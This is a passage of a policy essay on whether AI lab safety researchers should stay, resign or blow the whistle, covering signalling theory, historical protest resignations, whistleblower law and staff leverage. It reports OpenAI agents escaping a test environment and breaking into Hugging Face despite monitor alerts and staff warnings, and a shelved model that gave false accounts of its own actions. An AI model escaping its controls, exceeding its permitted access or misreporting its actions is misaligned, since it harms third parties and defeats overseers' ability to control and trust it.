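These charges don't apply equally to everyone. A researcher who invents a better way to train chatbots may well speed up the race. That charge is harder to make against the researcher who recommended a two-month delay, although the lab could still mention her tests in its publicity. Ellen also gives little evidence of how large these harms are, so a reader could accept all of them and still think the benefits are larger.

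Benjamin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that lists jobs at the labs, replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some of the organisation's readers, even in roles outside safety. Another commenter argued that the safety-washing would continue if any one researcher left, and that her successor would be less skilled and less motivated. The same commenter thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a lab will take the danger more seriously if some people there keep arguing that AI could kill everyone.

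Ellen answered the point about successors by saying he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs, since he wanted the AI safety community to stop endorsing the labs. He thought that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups told people not to work there, many more people would realise that someone had to restrict the labs. This is a reasonable argument for a boycott, but following it would be hard for the researcher with the dangerous model, because a less talented successor might not notice that the safeguards fail. The lab's customers would bear that risk well before any loss of respectability slowed the lab down.

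### Lending a lab her name

Holly Elmore, who campaigns with the group PauseAI for a halt to frontier AI development, is much blunter in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025). She tells employees who hope to influence their lab that they are deluded and should quit. In 2016 she thought it was worth putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, but she changed her mind around the time of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win. She argues that a new employee, as one among a thousand, will be changed by such a company without changing it.

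In another post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told her readers to be ashamed of their "complicity" and said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a lab. One reader replied that her earlier posts had helped persuade them to give PauseAI $30,000, and that it was a mistake to dismiss people like them. Shaming lab employees may persuade a few to leave, but it also gives those who stay a reason to avoid the campaigners, even though the campaigners could use their help.

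US officials faced a similar question after the 2016 election, when commentators argued about whether decent people could work for Donald Trump. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) reviews their advice. Daniel Drezner warned that agreeing to serve would be "a legitimizing act", while Susan Hennessey thought that people who stayed home to preserve their integrity would not make the world safer. Benjamin Wittes distinguished between political appointees, who affiliate themselves with an administration by accepting a post, and career civil servants, who don't. Labs have a similar division between a head of safety, who lends the company her reputation when she appears at launches, and a junior evaluator, whom few outsiders have heard of.

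Clark also discusses the legal scholar David Luban's distinction between a desk perpetrator, who sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers in an office, and a desk mitigator, who uses the same kind of office to temper bad policies. Luban notes that nobody can be a mitigator without some freedom to act. A safety researcher could test whether she is a mitigator by listing what her lab has done differently because she was there. If the list is empty after two years, she will find it hard to call herself one.

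The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered these objections in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), before taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but doesn't regard that as decisive. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks they are right to be there because their own work is good.

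Carlsmith took the point about respectability seriously, since people might see his move as a sign that they could trust the company, so he publicly stated the limits of his endorsement. He was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical at Anthropic, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. This is a good answer for someone with an audience and the standing to negotiate such terms, but most safety staff have neither. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his own evaluation might show that further training or deployment was unsafe.

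### Resignation as a signal

Williams remarked that George's situation was not public enough for his choice to influence other people. A resignation from a frontier lab can make the news, so it may have effects that George's refusal could not. Those effects depend largely on what the public can learn from the resignation.

Economists use signalling theory to explain how people prove things about themselves that others can't check. Anyone can say they are worried about AI, including someone who wants attention for a new company. An act is a costly signal of sincerity if a sincere person would accept the loss it involves and an insincere person would not. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $1 million in unvested equity by resigning to warn the public. If they don't believe the warning and expect to earn an extra $300,000 from the publicity, they will stay. But if a competitor offers them $2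 million to move, they might leave whether or not they believe it, so resigning no longer shows that they are sincere.

A listener can work out how much to learn from such an act with Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds, before the act, that the speaker is sincere. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the act is if she is sincere than if she is not. If a journalist thinks a critic is as likely to be sincere as not, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose he also thinks that 10% of sincere critics in her position would resign publicly, but only 1% of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so her public resignation raises the odds to 10 to 1, and the probability that she is sincere rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%.

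The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the journalist had started out more suspicious, with a 20% chance that she was sincere, the same act would raise his estimate to only 71%. If sincere critics were only twice as likely to resign, his estimate would rise from 50% to 67%. By this reasoning, Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose equity that made up most of what he owned is a strong signal of sincerity. So is Jacob Coxon's departure before any of his Anthropic stock had vested, unless he had reasons to leave that outsiders don't know about.

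The resignation makes the journalist almost sure that the person resigning believes the model is dangerous, but it doesn't establish that she is right. To judge that, he has to ask how much more often safety staff would resign over a model that was dangerous than over one that only seemed dangerous to them. If 3% would resign in the first case and 2% in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise his estimate that the model is dangerous from 50% to 60%.

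A sincere resignation is weaker evidence of danger when a lab has many safety staff. If a lab has 200, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the lab is dangerous and resigning, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The public would probably see a sincere resignation whether or not the lab was dangerous. Listeners therefore need other evidence about the person's judgement, such as their record of predictions and reasons that other experts can examine.

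### Freedom to speak

An employee who resigns no longer has to worry about losing permission to speak to the press or being moved off sensitive work. Elmore considers silence the real harm of working at a lab, and thinks it extends to people who hope to be hired and people who want to cooperate with friends at the labs. One commenter replied that a job at a lab gives people expertise and a better platform, and that a safety paper from Google DeepMind had more influence on public debate than it would have had from an unaffiliated group.

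A former employee can have some of the advantages of both insiders and outsiders, since she keeps her expertise and public credentials but no longer has a manager. However, her confidentiality agreement and any shares she can't yet sell still restrain her.

### What protest cost American officials

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who had resigned in the United States and Britain during the 20th century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government publicly, in terms that were "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their main figures:

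| | US, in protest | US, quietly | Britain, in protest | Britain, quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all who resigned | 8.7% | 91.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Later held an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of the Americans who resigned in protest ever held a government post again, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck blamed this gap on an American ethic of team play, under which people who broke ranks were punished. British ministers who resigned kept their seats in Parliament, so they still had a job and a platform.

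American officials who protested therefore seem to have sacrificed a lot, which makes a protest more credible. British protesters were slightly more likely to return to high office than their quiet colleagues, so voters had less reason to believe that a resigning minister was sincere. This suggests that if it became safe to resign from an AI lab, more people would speak out, but each resignation would be weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity.

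Shapiro doubted that the figures meant much. They don't show whether a protester failed to return because of the protest, because the other party took power, or because he no longer wanted a government job. He also questioned the motives of some of the book's heroes. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes, who left President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, and argued that he was too old to run for president and so could not have acted from self-interest. Truman said that Ickes had wanted to be president "in the worst way" and used to resign from Roosevelt's cabinet whenever he didn't get what he wanted. If Truman was right, listeners should have learned very little from Ickes's resignation.

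The comparison with labs is also loose. An official who offended the American government had offended the only employer that could give him the same kind of job back, whereas a safety researcher can apply to other labs and to nonprofits. Public protest has also become more common in Washington since the book appeared. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), four young diplomats caused a shock in the early 1990s by publicly resigning one after another, the first such wave since the resignations over the invasion of Cambodia. Clark counts more than 100 principled resignations in Trump's first term.

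*Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the Washington watchdog CREW, counted another 72 officials who had publicly resigned in protest during Donald Trump's second term. They included 21 technologists who left the US DOGE Service together in February 2025 and wrote that they would not use their expertise to "carry out or legitimize" its actions. CREW called this number of protest resignations "without known precedent", according to Common Dreams.

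### Successors, access and old knowledge

The usual objection to resigning is that someone less careful will take over. This happened in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox almost immediately.

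Shapiro credits the resignations of Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to force Nixon to hand over his White House tapes, bring about the appointment of a new special prosecutor and start the impeachment inquiry. He also credits Bork, who had opposed the firing but stayed because he thought another resignation would cripple the Justice Department. Bork kept the Watergate investigation running and appointed Cox's successor. So a protest can succeed even if a replacement carries out the disputed order. But Nixon had to answer to a Congress that could remove him, and a lab's executives rarely face anything so powerful.

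When a commenter asked Elmore what would happen if safety-minded employees left the labs in large numbers, she replied that almost nothing would change, because they weren't really helping. Another reader found this surprising given how much the labs pay. A third suggested that these employees might be helping their companies make money without making AI any safer. If so, the labs would want to replace them, but people who care about safety wouldn't need to worry about who replaced them.

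A researcher who leaves also loses her access. Carlsmith thinks labs are well placed to develop good ways of testing for danger and to share credible evidence of it, and a researcher who has left can't help with either. This is a serious loss if she is producing such evidence and the lab lets her publish it. She loses much less if executives have overruled her several times and she isn't allowed to show her results to anyone. She can also reduce the damage before she goes by finishing her reports and making sure colleagues who share her concerns know how to repeat her tests.

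Her inside knowledge then starts to go out of date. Weisband and Franck's definition covered officials who made their criticism within two years of leaving, but a lab may release several generations of models in that time. What she knows about a particular safeguard could be obsolete in months. Her knowledge of how the lab makes decisions should last longer, since the same executives may handle the next launch in the same way. She therefore has good reason to speak quickly if her complaint is about a model, and can wait longer if it is about the people in charge.

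### A letter that people can't misread

President Ford's press secretary, Jerald terHorst, resigned on 8 September 1974, the day Ford pardoned Nixon. His reason was hard to misunderstand, even for Ford's supporters who disagreed with it. In his letter, quoted by Salon (2010), he told Ford that he could not credibly defend the pardon when no such mercy had been given to young men who had evaded service in Vietnam for reasons of conscience, or to Nixon's former aides, some of whom were in prison over Watergate.

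Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic warned that the world was in peril but didn't specify why he was leaving, which makes it easy to misread. Readers who distrust Anthropic can take it as an accusation, while those who admire the company can take it as a personal reflection. Someone who resigns with a vague letter gives up as much as someone who resigns with a clear one, so the vague letter may be equally good evidence of sincerity. But readers learn only that the writer feels strongly about something. Clark found that officials resigned to avoid taking part in abuses, to dissociate themselves from an administration, or because they thought staying was futile. A researcher should at least make clear which of these reasons applies to her.

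A company may not be able to answer a specific accusation in specific terms. Shapiro argued that a president sometimes can't answer a critic fully without revealing secrets, and so attacks the critic instead. Labs have the same difficulty when the accusation concerns their safeguards.

Shapiro also warned that someone who has resigned wants the public to take her side and may choose her facts accordingly. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the week before his resignation helping the White House press Cox to accept limits on his investigation. The researcher can guard against being selective by including the facts that count against her. She could write that she recommended a two-month delay, that executives refused, and that some colleagues she respects thought the safeguards were good enough. She could also say what she expects to happen after the launch if she is right, so that people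 who can't see her tests can check her judgement later. A lawyer should read the letter first, because even the recommendation may be confidential.

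## The case for whistleblowing and what the law protects

A researcher's resignation letter usually can't include the test results that convinced her, because her confidentiality agreement still covers them. A whistleblower passes on specific information like this, usually to someone who can act on it. A regulator can demand the rest of the file from the lab, a legislative committee can summon its executives, and a newspaper can publish documents they would struggle to deny. The whistleblower may not have to resign, or even give her name.

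Reporting confidentially to officials suits evidence that they should see but nobody should publish, such as the details of how a model's safeguards fail. An official could read the evidence in confidence and have an expert repeat the test. But the official needs enough expertise to follow the report and enough legal power to act on it. If no law lets anyone delay the launch, the researcher may risk her career and officials may do no more than send the lab some questions.

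### When an employee may report, and when she must

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known moral test in the early 1980s, when he was writing about Ford's engineers and the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He thought employees owe their company some loyalty, so they need good reasons for exposing it. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he set out five conditions:

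1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the company's other internal channels, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has, or can get, documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right.
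5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George thought that going public was permissible if the first three conditions held, and a duty only if all five did.

The researcher whose executives rejected a two-month delay has met the second condition and could meet the third by writing to the board. The first is harder to meet because she doesn't know whether the model will do serious harm. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that attackers will use it to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $200 million, which most people would call serious if it were certain. Engineers will close a bridge without being sure it would collapse, so it seems reasonable to count a risk of this size as serious harm.

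She will probably fail the fourth condition, since colleagues who saw the same results think the safeguards are good enough. The fifth is doubtful too, because officials may have no power to stop a legal launch. De George's test would therefore permit her to report the danger but not require her to. If every employee reasoned this way, nobody would have a duty to report the dangers that are hardest to prove, which officials are also least likely to discover themselves.

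Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought De George's test didn't fit some of the most admired whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he discussed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly gave his evidence to a presidential commission after the shuttle had exploded and killed its crew, too late to prevent the harm.

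In Davis's view, whistleblowers have a duty to speak because they would otherwise be complicit in a wrong. An employee has this duty if she joined the organisation voluntarily, learned what she knows through her work there, and believes both that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

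Davis's theory covers serious moral wrongs even when they are legal, so she has to decide whether releasing the model is one or is an honest misjudgement by executives who heard both sides. She also has to ask how her work contributes to the wrong, given that she advised against the launch. If the lab tells customers that it tested the model thoroughly and leaves out what she found, it is using her work to support a misleading claim. Under the theory, she would then have a duty to correct the claim, even if she expected everyone to ignore her.

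If the lab doesn't use the work of the evaluator who found the fault, the theory may give her no duty, even though she could be the only person able to warn anyone. The engineers who trained the model would have a stronger duty than she would. De George's approach handles this better because it starts from the people who might be harmed.

### A danger that breaks no law

American law has mostly been less flexible than either philosopher's account. The United States has no single federal whistleblower statute (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only people who report a violation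 of the law. The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter complained about this gap.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body about it, because she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking.

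Staff can sometimes get around the gap by reporting something else the company did that may have been illegal. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to rewards for such reports and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

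The OpenAI complaint had a plausible legal basis. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. But no outcome of the complaint against OpenAI is publicly known. The SEC usually investigates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the matter. The whistleblowers didn't need to show that any model was dangerous, and even a victory would have changed only the contracts.

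### What the newer rules cover

California and the European Union have since adopted protections that apply specifically to AI, and the US Senate has a bill before it.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | A lawsuit, court orders and lawyers' fees | In force since January 2026 |
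| EU rules | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Compensation and court orders under national law | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection for AI Act reports from August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Not law |

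SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The researcher's model would help a human attacker, who would presumably be supervising it, so even a billion-dollar break-in might not qualify.

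SB 53 also protects reports that a lab has violated the law itself, and she may have a better chance with that kind of report. The law requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her lab skipped a test that its framework calls for, she can report a breach and not only a disagreement. Large labs must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

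Critics object that late amendments narrowed the law. Earlier drafts protected employees more generally, as well as some contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final version covers only employees who work on critical safety risks. Most safety staff should still qualify, but a product engineer who discovers that a colleague disabled a safeguard may not. Outside contractors hired by labs to attack their models before launch may not qualify either.

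Congress may also override parts of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Trahan was reportedly reworking the bill so that it would replace only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It isn't clear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower rules.

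The EU's rules protect reports of illegal conduct, and the AI Act makes more dangerous conduct illegal by requiring companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A lab that releases such a model with safeguards it knows to be weak may be breaching that duty. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for reports, which people can use anonymously and in any official EU language. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive was due to cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, so people who used the channel in its first eight months could not be sure of protection.

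The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities haven't taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. SB 53 and the federal bill don't protect disclosures to the press. Documents leaked to Vox led OpenAI to rewrite its exit papers within days, but neither measure would have protected the people who leaked them. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but might find it hard to enforce a European right against her American employer.

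### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* could protect the researcher even if her lab had broken no rule. She would need to reasonably believe that the lab had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this threshold to California's, and point out that courts have not taken "substantial and specific danger" to require a catastrophe. The researcher's managers could still argue that a danger was speculative, or that adding some safeguards was an appropriate response.

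The bill would also protect people who raise concerns internally. It would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security, because it covers any lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. The notes he sent to three outside researchers would not have qualified, because the researchers were neither officials nor managers. OpenAI could still have fired him over the notes if it could show that the memo had made no difference to its decision.

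The bill's rules on proof would help employees who dispute their employer's reasons for punishing them. Under these rules, borrowed from an aviation safety law, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This would matter in cases like that of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute.

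Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She would generally have to sue within three years of learning the relevant facts and no more than six years after the retaliation. No contract could make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration first. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so she should take legal advice before copying confidential files.

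Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups supported the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential.

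In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December either, so the amendment could in principle still pass with it. Otherwise, supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Sponsors from both parties should help, though they weren't enough in September.

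### Paying people to report

The federal bill offers no reward, but the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests money encourages at least some people to report.

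New York City's council has considered something similar for AI. One proposal would let members of the public complain about breaches of the city's AI rules and receive 25% of anything the city recovered as a result, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. IT之家's *纽约市议员提议立法奖励危险 AI 举报人，奖金来自收取的罚款* ("New York City council members propose rewarding people who report dangerous AI, with money from fines"), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the aim is to encourage insiders to expose dangerous practices. A separate bill would extend the city's whistleblower protections to employees and certain contractors who report a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. The council held a hearing on 5 October 2026, but the bills were not law then, and there is no public sign that it had voted on them by December.

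The reward might be too small to persuade anyone at a frontier lab. Another bill in the package sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 for each instance of deploying an AI model without outside validation and a way for a human operator to shut it down. A quarter of that is $6,250, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in equity. The reward would be larger if the city counted many instances. But the scheme wouldn't reward a researcher for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, because there would be no fine to share.

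### What happens to people who report

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what motivated earlier whistleblowers and what happened to them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. They recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing in each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources.

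Whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57% to 67% of the cases, depending on whether unclear cases are counted as retaliation. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped the careers of at least 17%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part for 27%, and at least a third had a grudge, so a mixed motive is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it to someone outside. This fits De George's advice to try internal channels first, and suggests that those channels often failed.

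These were famous cases in which the whistleblower got a report out. People who gave up, or whose employers quietly fixed the problem, rarely appear on such lists. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Even in a random sample, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 40% to 73%. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, whereas a safety researcher may be reporting a risk she can't measure well.

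Other studies give very different rates of retaliation, depending on whom they count. In the Dyck, Morse and Zingales study, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The Ethics Resource Center, a research group, surveyed more than 6,000 American workers in 2013. Of those who had reported misconduct, 21% said they had suffered retaliation, but most of those who reported had raised much smaller matters with a manager. A researcher who takes a frontier lab's secrets to a regulator under her own name is more like the first group. Her rare skills might protect her better than theirs did, but a lab could still do her a lot of damage without firing her, by taking away her access to new models.

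Anonymity would reduce the risk, but only four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought it, and two of them lost it. It would be especially hard to keep at a lab where only five people had seen a test result. The researcher could make herself harder to identify by waiting until the result had circulated more widely, but she has only a week before the launch.

Time is a more general problem for her. In 80% of the sample the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where its end date was known it typically lasted about three years, long enough for an investigation to make a difference. A regulator is unlikely to check her report and act on it within a week. She has a better chance of correcting something the lab does at every launch, such as ignoring its own framework, and each launch would give her more evidence.

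## How much leverage staff have inside the labs

No regulator is likely to stop a launch that is a week away, so the researcher with the dangerous model depends mostly on what she and her colleagues can do at work. They could threaten to leave together. They run the tests, and a launch sometimes needs their approval, so executives may hesitate to go ahead against their written advice. They also have expertise and, in a few cases, a reputation that would make outsiders listen.

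A lab that does what its safety staff want may have other reasons for doing it. Executives might delay a launch because a researcher convinced them, because journalists were asking questions, or because customers would have disliked the product. Nobody can see what the lab would have done under the same pressure if the researcher had kept quiet, so nobody can know how much she mattered. But it helps to look at when the lab changed its mind and what it gave up by doing so.

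### The staff revolt of November 2023

Goldman recounts that in November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, helped lead the effort. He was also a director, so he could vote on whether Altman kept his job, a power that hardly any lab employee has.

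Later reporting suggested that the directors acted because they believed Altman had misled them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that Tasha McCauley wanted to remove another director, Helen Toner. Sutskever had also reportedly listed 20 times he thought Altman had misled the company's executives. If these reports are right, the directors were more concerned about Altman's honesty than about any particular model.

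About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever apologised for his part in the firing and signed it too, alongside 738 others, according to Gizmodo. The signers threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The directors could have kept formal control of OpenAI but lost nearly everyone who knew how to run it, and they gave way within days.

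Commercial interests also helped bring Altman back, so the staff can't take all the credit. Investors wanted him to return, and many employees held equity that would have lost value if the company had fallen apart. But the investors had no vote on the board, and the threat of mass exit gave them a way to influence it. The directors probably wouldn't have backed down so quickly if the staff had carried on working.

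Safety staff would find it much harder to use this threat. If 739 signatures were 95% of the staff, OpenAI had about 780 employees. The Superalignment team had about 25 people, or roughly 3% of the company, so even if all of them had walked out, they would have needed support from engineers and salespeople. Slowing down would require those colleagues to give something up, whereas bringing back Altman protected what they already had.

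Microsoft's offer also let the signers threaten to leave without giving up their work. A safety researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down gains little by taking her team to a competitor, and if she leaves the industry, she can't promise her colleagues a similar salary.

Transformer found that four people known for their concerns about safety appear not to have signed the letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the end of the following May. The company fired Aschenbrenner, and the others left for various reasons. Their departures suggest they had few allies, but don't show that anyone punished them for not signing.

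Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his "conduct did not mandate removal". *The Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Staff who criticized Altman to the investigators would therefore have risked being identified, four months after almost all their colleagues had demanded his return.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

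Control of the tests is a more ordinary kind of leverage, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much it can vary. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Months later, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

*The New York Times* saw the messages and described them on 29 September in an article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response. Staff had also asked about other weaknesses for months, and two employees said the company had dismissed each question or acted on it too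 slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised it needed to move faster. His reply, as the article quotes it, doesn't deny the exchange. The *Times* disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the two employees had an obvious interest in showing they had been right. But the messages predate the breach, so nobody wrote them with hindsight.

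It is uncertain whether the extra monitoring would have prevented the breach. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool did alert OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on call investigated and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

On that occasion, staff seem to have had the authority to stop a test and chose not to use it. They may have misread the alert. But even staff with that authority can have good reasons never to use it, because anyone on call who stops a test over a false alarm has to explain the delay to every team waiting for the result, and will usually face no trouble for letting it run.

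In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is some evidence that the two employees had asked for the right thing, but it isn't conclusive, because the people who built the monitors already knew what had happened.

The two employees got nothing when they asked. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the breach and paused training of its most advanced models in September, but the breach and the public reaction to it explain this much better than the emails do. The emails may have been useful to other people later. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats cited the warnings in a letter to Altman dated 29 October and pointed out that the company's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned them.

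Such emails could also matter in court. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A warning written before the event is good evidence that someone foresaw a problem. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major lab had identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. California also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports, and no court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The researcher should therefore put her recommendation in writing, even if she expects to lose, and say exactly what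 she thinks could go wrong.

Staff had more success with a smaller problem. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Their report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such flaws until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. They got the report to the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw without having to delay a launch.

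### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it gave a false account of its own actions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

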